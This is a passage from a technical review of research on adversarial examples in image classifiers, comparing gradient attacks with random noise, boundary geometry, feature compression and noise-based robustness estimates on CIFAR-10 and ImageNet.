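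### Random draws among adversarial directions

An attacker could also know a good subspace without knowing which direction to take in it. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, studied such subspaces for 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. For each image, an optimizer searched for the shortest perturbation that caused an error, then for the shortest one perpendicular to the first, and so on until it had 50 perpendicular directions. The optimizer kept every perturbed image within the valid pixel range, since clipping afterwards would change the angles. Paiton and colleagues then drew 100 random directions within the subspace spanned by those 50 and located the decision boundary along each.

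They compared two copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, one with ordinary ("natural") training and the other with adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The next table, computed from the accuracies in the study, gives the share of images that each network mislabels when the perturbation follows the shortest or the tenth of these directions.

| Length of perturbation (ℓ2) | Natural, shortest | Natural, tenth | Adversarially trained, shortest | Adversarially trained, tenth |
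|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

Adversarial training moves the decision boundary several times farther from the images, but most images still have at least ten perpendicular directions in which a perturbation of length 2 crosses it.

At least 43 of the 100 images have ten perpendicular directions that reach an error within 0.25, but no error found within 0.1. A single flat boundary would have to lie closer than that. If it is at distance r and perpendicular directions reach it at distances a₁, a₂ and so on, the sum of all the (r/aᵢ)² is at most 1, so ten directions can all reach it within 0.25 only if r is below 0.08. For these images, either the boundary bends toward the image or several other classes are close by, unless the optimizer missed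 a much shorter perturbation.

This is consistent with the flat boundaries found in 2016 and 2018, because those tests used random directions. Paiton and colleagues computed the boundary's curvature directly and found it notably larger within adversarial subspaces than within random ones. Every boundary point they examined curved toward the image in some directions and away from it in others. Adversarial training flattened the boundary, more so in adversarial subspaces than in random ones. A √d rule can therefore work well for noise even when the boundary bends strongly in a few dozen directions. Noise barely enters those directions, since a random direction in 3,072 dimensions has only about 13% of its length in any given 50-dimensional subspace.

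Random directions do much better within the adversarial subspace. As Paiton and colleagues added dimensions, the average distance to the boundary grew slowly, with most of the increase in the first few. For one image, random directions in the 50-dimensional subspace reached the boundary at an average distance of 0.093. The farthest boundary point along the random directions was usually not much farther than the farthest one along the perpendicular directions, especially after adversarial training.

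These distances exclude every draw that met the boundary outside the valid pixel range, which could be up to 60% of draws for the naturally trained network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one. Some of the excluded draws may have pushed a black or white pixel only slightly out of range, while others may have gone much farther, so the averages could understate the distance to the boundary. The study also did not measure random draws from the full space, so it gives no distance ratio to compare with √d.

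The number of short directions depends heavily on the data. On MNIST, perturbations of length 2 cut the naturally trained network's accuracy to 1.8% along the shortest direction but only to 93.6% along the tenth. On CIFAR-10, perturbations of length 0.25 cut the network's accuracy to 1.9% along the shortest direction and 10.5% along the tenth. Architecture mattered less than training. A much larger network, WideResNet-70-16, showed the same pattern, and its adversarially trained version had somewhat longer distances.

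### High dimension or what networks learn

As in the linear case, the √d ratio doesn't explain why the attack distance is so short. Even if high dimension explains the ratio, the short distance could have another cause.

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility in Neural Networks*, show that a network's adversarial distance can be as little as 1/√d of that of the best possible classifier for the same data. Earlier work found the same factor when comparing attacks with noise on one classifier, whereas this result compares two classifiers under attack.

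Their short paper *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2026) uses an example to show where the loss comes from. Each input is a list of d values, made by multiplying d coin flips, each +1 or −1, by a random matrix. The label is the last coin flip. Any two inputs with different labels are at least a constant times √d apart, so a classifier that looks up the nearest of the 2^d possible inputs can withstand perturbations of up to half that distance.

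A linear network that gets every label right has to cancel out the other d − 1 coin flips, so it can use only the part of the last flip's effect that is perpendicular to the effects of all the others. The full effect has a length of about √d, but the perpendicular part has a length of around 1 however large d is. An attacker needs to change only that part. Gao and colleagues use the term feature compression for the network's failure to use most of what separates the classes.

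For nonlinear networks, the comparison is between two routes from an image to another class. Moving in a straight line toward an image of that class changes the network's output only through the movement's component along the gradient, which is often small. An attacker who follows the gradient gets the full effect of each step, so they usually need a much shorter path, provided the gradients are of similar size along both routes.

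The short paper's detailed test is small. Gao and colleagues trained ten networks on inputs of 12 values and predicted the compression to within 0.05 of the measured value in nine of them. For the tenth, they predicted 0.07 but measured 0.78, because training had settled on a different direction from the one the theory assumes. Inputs of 7 to 17 values provide little evidence about a √d law, since √17 is only about 4. The longer paper also reports a close match for networks trained on ImageNet. The theory shows that compression can cause the loss, and the "may be" in the short paper's title seems to fit the evidence better than the "is" in the longer paper's title.

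An earlier version of the hypothesis appears in *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2019), which points out that a digit classifier reduces 784 pixel values to ten outputs and argues that this kind of compression makes fragility unavoidable. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) shows that networks that depend mostly on a few neurons or directions can develop a small number of highly sensitive directions, and that this weakness persisted under adversarial training. That would fit the adversarial subspaces found on CIFAR-10, though the study that found those subspaces and this one did not test each other's networks.

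A better classifier will not always help against attacks. *Derivation of Information-Theoretically Optimal Adversarial Attacks with Applications to Robust Machine Learning* (2020) examines problems in which even the theoretically best decision system is vulnerable, because the data for different classes lie close together.

Several theorems go further and derive adversarial examples from the high dimension of the input space, whatever the classifier. They assume that the images of each class are spread fairly evenly through that space, where nearly every point is close to the edge of any region that fills less than half of it. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) checked this assumption on photographs of seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures that the network had to attribute to one of ten image generators. They fitted a box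 around each class and found that its volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixels grew. With class regions that small, the theorem they examined gives a negative lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example, which is uninformative because no probability is below zero.

They then trained 192 networks on the same pictures at sizes from 64×64 to 400×400 pixels, using four architectures and three defences besides ordinary training. For each network, they found the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, this change shrank by a factor of about 6 on the food photographs and more than 20 on the generated pictures between the smallest and largest sizes, so attacks were less visible on larger images.

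The trend looks different when measured by ℓ2 length. The larger images have 39 times as many values, so a perturbation of the same length would have a mean squared change 39 times smaller. The measured mean squared change fell by less than that, so the length increased, from about 2.0 to 5.2 on the food photographs and from 0.93 to 1.2 on the generated pictures. The exception was the undefended ResNet-50 on the generated pictures, where the length fell from 0.29 to 0.16. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report no random-noise baseline, so their results cover the adversarial distance but not the gap.

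The change per pixel needed to fool a network did not have to fall as images grew. A network could average each large picture down to 64×64 pixels and then classify it as the small network does. To fool it, an attacker would have to change those averages by as much as before, which takes the same mean squared change per pixel at any size. The ℓ2 length of the change would then rise by a factor of 6.25 between the smallest and largest images, compared with 2.6 on the food photographs and 1.3 on the generated pictures. The networks trained on large images must have relied on finer detail, which is easier to disturb. They also tended to be more accurate on unaltered images, and averaging would probably lose some of that accuracy. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open how much of the vulnerability comes from the geometry of the data and how much from the networks, but for a fixed set of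 pictures, the comparison with averaging indicates that a good part of it comes from what the networks learned.

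## Image classifiers tested with up to 700,000 random perturbations per image

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) first searched for a short attack on each image. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations from an ℓ2 ball with a radius five times the length of that attack, and recorded whether any of them changed the network's answer. On CIFAR-10, at least one did so for only 2.6% of the test images on which the attack had succeeded. They repeated the test with radii of one, two and ten times the attack's length.

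Sutton and colleagues trained a separate small network for each pair of classes in CIFAR-10, such as aeroplanes and cats. They did the same for Fashion MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and for a German collection of traffic signs. For ImageNet, they tested pretrained copies of ResNet-50 and VGG-19, which choose among 1,000 classes, on 20,480 images. The attack computes one gradient, at the original image, and divides it by its length to get a direction. It then tries 256 lengths from 0 to 5 in that direction and keeps the shortest one that causes an error.

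The noise columns below give the share of attacked images on which at least one of the 2,000 draws also caused an error. For the three smaller datasets, the figures are medians over pairs of classes.

| Test images | Values per image | Attack succeeds | Noise, 2× attack length | Noise, 5× | Noise, 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 41% |
| Fashion MNIST | 784 | 53% | 0.09% | 13% | 57% |
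| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 77% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150,528 | 94% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 150,528 | 97% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 1.4% |

An image counts as failed if even one of its 2,000 random perturbations changes the network's answer, so a single perturbation is much less effective than these figures suggest. For one photograph of a cat, the attack had a length of 1.94. Of the 2,000 random perturbations ten times as long, 83 changed the answer, even though they shifted some pixel values by more than the full range from black to white. For a photograph of an aeroplane, four of the 2,000 did. Results also varied between pairs of classes. At five times the attack's length, noise fooled the network on 0.1% of images for the pair of frogs and horses, but on 17% for aeroplanes and trucks.

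The success rates at ten times the attack's length are far higher than they would be if the boundary were flat and lay at the attack's distance. For an image with 3,072 values, noise of that length should then succeed about once in 70 million draws, so 2,000 draws should fool the network on about one image in 36,000, but they fooled it on 41% of images. The most likely reason is that the one-step attack often missed the shortest perturbation. Sutton and colleagues treat its length only as an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, and if it were 1.6 times the true distance, 2,000 draws would have an even chance of fooling the network. On one pair of traffic signs, even noise no longer than the attack fooled the network on 1.8% of the images, which almost certainly means that much shorter attacks existed. Curved boundaries may also have raised the success rates, and at ten times the attack's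 length many inputs no longer resembled anything in the training data.

The low rates on ImageNet fit the √d rule. Each ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so √d is 388, compared with 55 for CIFAR-10. Against a flat boundary, 2,000 random draws have an even chance of at least one success only when the noise is about 114 times as long as the shortest attack, compared with 16 times on CIFAR-10. Sutton and colleagues also suggest that the higher dimension explains the difference.

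### Why a classifier can be accurate, stable under noise and easy to attack

Sutton and colleagues explain this combination with a simple model. Each class's points fill a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and the two balls' centres are a short distance apart, say 0.1. The decision boundary is the flat surface halfway between the centres, 0.05 from each. In two dimensions, the balls would overlap almost completely, so the classifier would be nearly useless.

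In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat cut through its centre. In d = 3,072 dimensions, a random point in the ball is typically about 1/√d, or 0.018, from the cut. The classifier is accurate because a point has to be nearly three times that far toward the other class to fall on the wrong side of the boundary, and only about 0.3% of points are.

Few points lie far from the boundary either, which makes the classifier easy to attack. A push of 0.1 straight toward the other class fools it on 99.7% of points, although two points of the same class are typically 1.4 apart. Random noise of length 0.5, five times as long as that push, typically moves a point only about 0.009 toward or away from the boundary and raises the error rate from 0.3% to just 0.7%.

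For centres at distance ε from the boundary and noise drawn from a ball of radius δ, Sutton and colleagues prove that the error rate is at most

(1 − (ε/(1 + δ))²)^(d/2)

if the points fill each ball evenly. If they are up to A times denser in some places, the bound is A times as large. It is loose at d = 3,072, where it allows 18% instead of 0.7%, but it falls exponentially as d grows. Even noise of length 2.5, which causes errors on about 15% of points at d = 3,072, would do so on only about three in ten trillion at the size of an ImageNet image.

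The gradient in this model points straight at the boundary from every point, so an attacker can compute it once and use the same direction everywhere, as with the linear classifier. At d = 3,072, a perturbation that pushes one point more than 0.1 past the boundary has at least a 95% probability of also fooling the classifier on another random point of that class. A more general version of the theory allows any distribution of data and a boundary that ripples around a flat surface, but its guarantees weaken as the ripples get steeper.

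### How random testing can miss the weakness

In a second model, each class fills half a ball, and the flat faces of the two halves touch at the decision boundary. Noise of length 0.5 changes about 15% of the classifier's answers, however many dimensions there are. If each half moves back from the boundary by 0.05, the rate in 3,072 dimensions drops below one in 20 million. Sutton and colleagues conclude that even a small gap between the data and the boundary can keep random tests from detecting a classifier's weakness.

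When the margin disappears, noise succeeds more often because the classifier becomes much easier to attack, but noise remains less efficient than an attack. At d = 3,072, a typical point in the half-balls is then only about 0.012 from the boundary, so noise of length 0.5 is about 40 times as long as the shortest attack.

A network can therefore pass a demanding noise test and still have a serious weakness. Suppose a tester adds random noise of length 5 to a 32×32 colour image 2,000 times, and the network passes if its answer never changes. A network with a flat decision boundary only 0.4 from the image would pass 99 times out of 100. The same is true of a boundary 0.06 away for an image of ImageNet size. If the noise is a fixed multiple of the attack's length, the number of draws needed to find an error grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Noise long enough to cause occasional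 errors is more informative, because the error rate depends on the distance to the boundary.

Training on noise did not remove the weakness either, as Goodfellow and colleagues had found on MNIST. Sutton and colleagues retrained their networks for nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes with random noise added to the images. With uniform noise between −1 and 1 on every value, the median test accuracy fell from 95.8% to 84.0%, and the attack fooled the networks on a median of 97% of the images they still classified correctly, up from 90%. With noise between −0.1 and 0.1, accuracy fell by only about a point, but the average successful attack became shorter for all nine pairs. The noise may have smoothed the networks so that a single gradient pointed to the boundary more accurately, so the boundaries need not have moved closer.

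### What 700,000 draws add

In 2026, Rossolini tested random noise against ResNet-50 on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ budgets of up to 25/255. The number of draws per image doubled repeatedly from 2 to 2,048, then jumped to 700,000, and an image counted as failed if any draw changed the classifier's answer. Even with 700,000 draws, this best-of-N noise caused errors on far fewer images than FGSM, PGD and two other gradient attacks, except at large budgets, where its error rate became comparable.

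Extra draws help only a little, as they did against the linear classifier. The best of 2,000 draws goes about 3.4 standard deviations in the attack's direction, and the best of 700,000 goes about 4.8. Against a flat boundary on ImageNet, taking 350 times as many draws therefore reduces the perturbation length needed for an even chance of success from 114 to 82 times the adversarial distance.

An attacker using best-of-N noise has to submit each random draw to the network to see whether the answer changes, because the draw alone doesn't show whether it will work. A white-box attacker can prepare the perturbation on a private copy of the network and submit it once. The comparison at 700,000 draws is therefore between knowing the weights and seeing 700,000 answers without using any of them to choose later draws.

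Part of the gap in this test may come from the small size of the noise. Rossolini's way of scaling Gaussian noise to an ℓ∞ budget gives it little more than a fifth of a sign attack's ℓ2 length at ImageNet size. At ε = 8/255, it changes a typical pixel value by less than 2/255. If the 700,000 draws used this scaling, noise that changed every pixel value by the full budget, with random signs, would have been a stronger test. Against a flat boundary, it would reach the same error rate as the Gaussian noise with about a fifth of the budget.

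### Noise that leans toward the attack

Rossolini also tested noise that lies between a random draw and an attack. Let v be the attack's direction, scaled to ℓ2 length 1, and let z be a vector of independent Gaussian values with standard deviation 1. Each draw starts as

ξ = κv + z

and the test then rescales ξ to the size of the attack in the attack's own norm. The concentration parameter κ sets how strongly the noise leans toward the attack. At κ = 0 it is ordinary random noise, and as κ grows it approaches the attack itself. The share of draws that cause an error is the directional perturbation risk, which Rossolini estimated from 256 draws per image.

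The vector z has a length of about √d and is almost perpendicular to v. The cosine of the angle between the noise and the attack is therefore about

κ / √(d + κ²)

where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction.

Rossolini chose κ = d^(1/4) as a convenient reference value, not an optimum. It is about 19 for ImageNet and 7 for CIFAR-10. At this value, the cosine for ImageNet is only 0.05, and the lean adds almost nothing to the vector's length. Near this value, the images that failed most often were still mostly the same as under ordinary noise, though the two rankings were beginning to diverge.

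Random sampling would practically never produce noise at the reference value, though the paper treats such noise as statistically plausible. In ordinary noise, the component of z along v is typically about 1, and the largest in 700,000 draws is about 4.8. A component of 19 would take more than 10⁸⁰ draws. Generating this noise therefore requires some knowledge of the attack's direction, so κ is more useful as a measure of partial knowledge.

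On ImageNet, Rossolini used 2,000 images and four networks with ordinary training. VGG-16, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-101 are convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image. ViT-B is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. The table compares single-step FGSM with 20-step PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The cosines are calculated from κ and apply before rescaling.

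| Network | Attack | Attack succeeds | Errors at reference κ | κ for 25% errors | Cosine at that κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | FGSM | 97.7% | 13.0% | 38 | 0.10 |
| VGG-16 | PGD-20 | 99.9% | 1.9% | 203 | 0.46 |
| ResNet-50 | FGSM | 92.9% | 9.4% | 52 | 0.13 |
| ResNet-50 | PGD-20 | 100% | 1.5% | 244 | 0.53 |
| WideResNet-101 | FGSM | 87.1% | 6.1% | 67 | 0.17 |
| WideResNet-101 | PGD-20 | 99.9% | 1.1% | 296 | 0.61 |
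| ViT-B | FGSM | 64.5% | 4.5% | 114 | 0.28 |
| ViT-B | PGD-20 | 99.7% | 0.9% | 379 | 0.70 |

PGD-20 fooled ResNet-50 on essentially every image, but noise biased toward the PGD-20 direction caused errors in only 1.5% of draws when κ was at its reference value. Some of those errors might have occurred under ordinary noise too. κ had to reach 244 to produce a 25% error rate. FGSM fooled the networks on fewer images, but at the reference value, noise around its direction caused errors five to seven times as often as noise around the PGD-20 direction.

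The four networks rank in the same order under both attacks, with VGG-16 the easiest to fool with directional noise and ViT-B the hardest. The FGSM result for ViT-B is harder to compare because FGSM itself succeeds on only 64.5% of images, which makes a 25% average harder to reach. PGD-20 succeeds on almost every image, so its κ of 379 on ViT-B is better evidence that the noise has to stay closer to the attack's direction on ViT-B than on the other networks.

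The order of architectures was different on CIFAR-10, where VGG-16 was the harder network. At 4/255, PGD-20 needed a κ of 61 on ResNet-32 and 84 on VGG-16. The κ values are lower than on ImageNet only because the images are smaller. The corresponding cosines, 0.74 and 0.83, are higher than any in the ImageNet table. At the reference value, directional noise caused errors in 1.8% of draws on ResNet-32 and 1.2% on VGG-16.

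Rossolini also compared each ImageNet image's failure rate with the network's confidence in its original answer, this time using noise around the direction of an attack designed for the study. At κ = 5, the network had low confidence on most of the images that nearly always failed. On ViT-B at κ = 20, every image with a confidence above 80% failed in fewer than half of the draws. Images near the decision boundary tend to have low confidence, and a small perturbation in the right direction is enough to change their classification.

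### Why the stronger attack finds a narrower failing region

FGSM's single gradient measures the effect of small changes to the original image, while PGD computes its later gradients at images it has already altered. Some of PGD's later changes may therefore raise the loss only when the earlier ones are present at nearly full strength. Directional noise contains only a fraction of the perturbation, so those later changes may have little effect. PGD also optimizes for the highest loss at a single point, regardless of whether the points around it are errors too.

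How far the noise moves in the attack's direction supports this explanation. At 4/255 on ImageNet, an attack that uses the full budget at every pixel has an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, while the rescaled noise has a length of only about 1.3 or 1.4. The noise causes a 25% error rate on ResNet-50 both at κ = 52, where it moves about 0.17 in the FGSM direction, and at κ = 244, where it moves about 0.75 in the PGD-20 direction. Close to the original image, the PGD-20 direction is therefore roughly a quarter as efficient. The value κ = 244 also overstates how closely the noise must resemble the attack, because the noise moves only about an eighth as far in the PGD-20 direction as the full attack does.

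Under an ℓ2 budget, rescaling doesn't shorten the noise, and the difference between the attacks is smaller. The next table gives the κ that each attack needed to reach a 25% error rate on ImageNet.

| Network | FGSM, ℓ2 budget 1.0 | PGD-20, ℓ2 budget 1.0 | FGSM, ℓ2 budget 2.0 | PGD-20, ℓ2 budget 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 27 | 60 | 17 | 50 |
| ResNet-50 | 39 | 68 | 25 | 56 |
| WideResNet-101 | 49 | 79 | 31 | 66 |
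| ViT-B | 110 | 116 | 51 | 78 |

More steps do not always lead to a narrower region. On ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, increasing PGD from 5 to 20 steps raised the required κ from 153 to 244, while the attack's success rate rose only from 99.9% to 100%. The other three networks showed the same pattern. But with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, the required κ was nearly the same for 5 and 20 steps on every network.

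Step size may also matter. Rossolini's ℓ∞ version of PGD used steps of 2/255, so at a budget of 4/255 it could reach the limit in two steps and then switch pixel values back and forth. MI-FGSM, another iterative attack, took steps of one tenth of the budget and carried over part of the earlier gradients as momentum. It succeeded on 99.9% of the ResNet-50 images and needed a κ of only 54, so an attack can be strong without finding such a narrow region.

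Rossolini designed the directional noisy (DN) attack to look for broader failing regions. At each of ten steps, it draws ten noisy perturbations biased toward its current direction, computes the gradient at each and follows the average. On ResNet-50 at 4/255, the DN attack succeeded on 99.0% of images and needed a κ of 41, with errors in 10.6% of draws at the reference value. That error rate is only slightly higher than FGSM's 9.4%, and the DN attack uses about 100 times as many gradient computations, though the attack itself succeeded on more images than FGSM.

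### One direction among many

The error rate around one attack's direction does not describe all the directions in which a network fails. In Rossolini's tests on the same ResNet-50, the error rate was 1.5% around the directions found by PGD-20 and 10.6% around those found by DN. Directions that none of the attacks found may have even broader failing regions. On CIFAR-10, Paiton and colleagues found dozens of perpendicular directions that led from a single image to an error.

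A failing region with a simple shape can also produce a low error rate. Suppose the boundary is flat and the attack takes the shortest path to it under an ℓ2 budget. At a cosine of 0.05 with the attack direction, the noise moves the image toward the boundary by only a twentieth of the attack's length. If the boundary is a tenth of the attack's length away, nearly every draw leaves the answer unchanged, even though every image beyond the boundary is misclassified. The measure therefore depends on the distance to the boundary as well as the width of the failing region.

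Rossolini presents the risk as a property of a particular attack direction, so these objections apply mainly to anyone who uses it to rank networks. Only κ = 0 gives every direction an equal chance, but at that setting errors can be too rare to count even with 700,000 draws. The multi-level splitting method of Webb and colleagues can estimate such rare failures without first choosing an attack direction, but it relies on the network's scores, which provide more feedback than best-of-N noise uses.

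## Predicting the nearest adversarial example from errors in Gaussian noise

If Gaussian noise is large enough to cause occasional errors, the error rate can be used to estimate how close the decision boundary is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used this estimate in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* to argue that adversarial examples are about as close to ordinary images as one would expect from the networks' errors on noisy images.

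For a flat boundary the estimate is exact. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has a component toward the boundary that also has standard deviation σ, however many values the image has. If the boundary is at distance r, a draw crosses it with probability μ = Φ(−r/σ), where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for r gives

r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ and is negative for any μ below one half.

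Suppose σ is 0.1 and 1% of draws cause an error. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the boundary is 0.23 away. For a 32×32 colour image, the noise has a length of about 5.5, which is 24 times that distance, the same ratio found for linear classifiers. In three dimensions, noise with the same σ would have a length of only 0.17, less than the distance to the boundary. The 1% error rate implies the same boundary distance in both cases, and only the length of the noise depends on d.

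### What holds for a boundary of any shape

A real boundary can bend, which may make the formula wrong for the clean image, but the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality still gives a result about the noisy images. If we enlarge the set of all inputs that the network gets wrong by adding every point within a distance ε, the set contains a larger share of the noisy images. According to the theorem, this share grows most slowly when the original set has a single flat edge. In that case, it grows from μ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ), which reaches one half at ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). For any network, at least half of the noisy images are therefore within that distance of an error.

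With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, at least half of the noisy images are within a distance of 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% are within 0.47. Almost every noisy image that the network classifies correctly is therefore vulnerable to a small perturbation.

The theorem does not extend to the clean image. A network could classify every image within 5.71 of the clean image correctly and every image beyond that distance incorrectly. The length of the noise varies slightly around 5.54, so about 1% of draws go past 5.71. A typical noisy image is about 0.16 from an error, in line with the theorem, but the clean image is 5.71 from one. Rare errors in noise therefore prove that noisy images have adversarial examples nearby, but whether the clean image has one at a similar distance depends on the shape of the decision boundary, which has to be measured.

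### Measured distances on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Ford and colleagues tested three copies of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. One was trained normally, one was trained adversarially, and one was trained on images with added Gaussian noise, with σ drawn at random between 0 and 0.4. For ImageNet, they used two copies of Inception v3, an image classifier from Google, one trained normally and the other with noise.

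For each test image, they found the σ at which Gaussian noise caused an error 1% of the time, then used PGD to search for the nearest error within an ℓ2 distance of 1. If the decision boundary were flat, the nearest error would be 2.33σ away. For most images, the measured distance was close to this prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated from it most, with errors farther away than predicted.

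They also looked at two-dimensional slices through single images. The predictions below use the flat-boundary formula.

| Network and noise | Error rate in noise | Predicted distance | Distance found by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.04 | 0.21% as printed | 0.081 | 0.159 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.05 | 1.7% | 0.106 | 0.12 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.246 | 0.189 |

The first row probably contains a misprint, because a predicted distance of 0.081 corresponds to an error rate of 2.1%, while an error rate of 0.21% would give 0.115. Whichever figure is correct, the closest error PGD found was farther away than predicted, possibly because PGD missed a closer one.

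The ImageNet row counts only errors in which the network labelled a panda as a miniature poodle. When Ford and colleagues allowed PGD to produce any wrong label, it found an error at a distance of only 0.024, labelled "indri", a kind of lemur. If the boundary at that distance were flat, 38% of the noisy images would be errors. Either noise very often produced the label "indri", or the boundary bends away from the image, so that few random draws cross it.

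To compare the networks with the theorem, Ford and colleagues made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran 200 steps of PGD from each copy, and took the median distance to an error. For all five networks, this distance was close to the largest possible under the theorem at the network's error rate in noise. The errors could therefore be much farther from the noisy images only if the network made fewer errors in noise, and most of the benefit of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 came from this reduction in errors. Noise training and adversarial training both raised the tolerated noise and the distance to the nearest error, but noise training had the larger effect on the tolerated noise and adversarial training had the larger effect on the distance.

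For most images, these results can be explained without the "pockets" that Szegedy and colleagues proposed. One nearly flat boundary close to the image can account for both the nearby adversarial example and the rare errors in noise. In the two main slices, the error PGD found and an error found by random noise lay in the same connected region. Other slices were more complicated, and in one of them the two errors had different labels.

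Noise errors can also reveal the direction of an attack. On the CIFAR-10 image with a 1.7% error rate, Ford and colleagues averaged many noisy versions that the network got wrong. The parts of the noise unrelated to the error mostly cancelled, and the network also got the average wrong, though it was only 0.33 from the clean image. A single draw of that noise has a length of about 2.8, and the PGD attack had a length of 0.12. Anyone who can see the network's answers can compute such an average without knowing the weights.

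### Why passing a noise test proves little

Sutton and colleagues found that a network can pass a noise test and still be easy to attack. One reason is that the distance to the boundary grows very slowly as errors in noise become rarer. The table gives this distance for a flat boundary, with σ = 0.1 and d = 3,072.

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the boundary | Length of the noise divided by that distance |
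|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 43 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 18 |
| One in a million | 0.48 | 12 |
| One in a billion | 0.60 | 9 |

A network that fails on one in a billion draws of Gaussian noise is robust to that noise for any practical purpose, yet an attack one-ninth as long as the noise is still enough to cause an error. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away from the input.

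Trained networks are far from such rates. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. For about 40% of the test images, a network trained and tested with noise of σ = 0.1 misclassified at least one in a thousand noisy copies. If the boundaries were flat, each of those images would have an error within a distance of 0.31.

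In the published version of *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford and colleagues proposed using error rates on noisy images as an easy check on new defences. Several published ImageNet defences that later attacks broke had not improved robustness to Gaussian noise either, so this check would have raised doubts about them early.

The check can also be misleading. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network resists small ℓ∞ perturbations, but under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 it classified only 78.2% of images correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It seems to have learned to round each pixel toward black or white. Rounding removes small changes but can turn a large random change into a full switch from black to white, so the network's response is far from linear.

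### Obvious mistakes and excusable ones

Kindermans and Staats (2022) found in *When adversarial examples are excusable* that a network's ordinary test errors were mostly on difficult images, while adversarial errors occurred on almost any image, including easy ones. This seems hard to reconcile with the title of Ford and colleagues' paper. If adversarial examples follow from test error, one might expect to find them mainly near the images that the network already gets wrong.

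Kindermans and Staats trained networks to decide whether a curve in a 60×60 greyscale drawing crosses itself. A program drew each curve from a list of parameters and computed the correct label, so they could train the networks on 66 million drawings without repeating any. They could also measure how difficult a drawing was by changing its parameters until the curve gained or lost a crossing. The smallest change they found is an upper bound on the distance to the true class boundary, where the correct answer changes.

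The network, a ResNet-34, classified 98.75% of new drawings correctly. Of the drawings it misclassified, 53% were within 0.019 of the true boundary in parameter space, compared with 6% of all drawings. PGD on the pixels with an ℓ2 budget of 0.15, a typical change of 0.0025 per pixel, cut accuracy to 12.86%. The drawings this attack succeeded on were no closer to the true boundary than drawings in general. When the attack could change only the curve's parameters, so that the result was always a normal drawing of a curve, accuracy never fell below 94.8%.

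The findings are compatible because Kindermans and Staats measured errors on clean drawings, while Ford and colleagues measured errors on noisy images. An easy image can be far from the true class boundary and still have noisy versions nearby that the network gets wrong, since an ordinary network never sees noisy images in training. The flat-boundary formula predicts that if an attack of length 0.15 reaches an error, noise with σ = 0.08 should cause one in at least 3% of noise samples. Most drawings, including easy ones, should therefore have an appreciable error rate in such noise.

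After Kindermans and Staats trained the network on drawings with added noise of σ = 0.08, its accuracy under the same attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, as this explanation would lead us to expect. Most of the remaining adversarial errors were on drawings near the true boundary, where a person might also hesitate. PGD was still much more effective than random noise of the same length, and Kindermans and Staats explain part of that difference with the isoperimetric inequality.

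The practical disagreement is over how much training on noisy images helps. It removed 92% of the adversarial errors on the drawings but helped only moderately on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. The noise-trained CIFAR-10 network had overfit its training set substantially, which is much harder to do with 66 million drawings that never repeat.

Noise training was less effective on larger drawings. At 120×120 pixels, an attack of length 0.30 makes the same typical change per pixel as one of length 0.15 at 60×60. Under the longer attack, the noise-trained network's accuracy was 88.52%, lower than at 60×60, even though the ordinary network was more accurate on clean drawings at the larger size. Kindermans and Staats do not expect noise training to keep working as images get larger, because the region around the drawings that the network has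 to learn grows exponentially with the length of the attack.

### A radius that no attacker can beat

A defender can use the same formula to obtain a guarantee. In randomised smoothing, the defender adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each and returns the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves how far an attacker has to move an input before that answer can change.

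Suppose there are two classes and the network returns the correct class, A, for a fraction p of the noisy copies, where p is above one half. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, which shifts the centre of the noise by the same amount. The proof allows for the worst possible network with that value of p.

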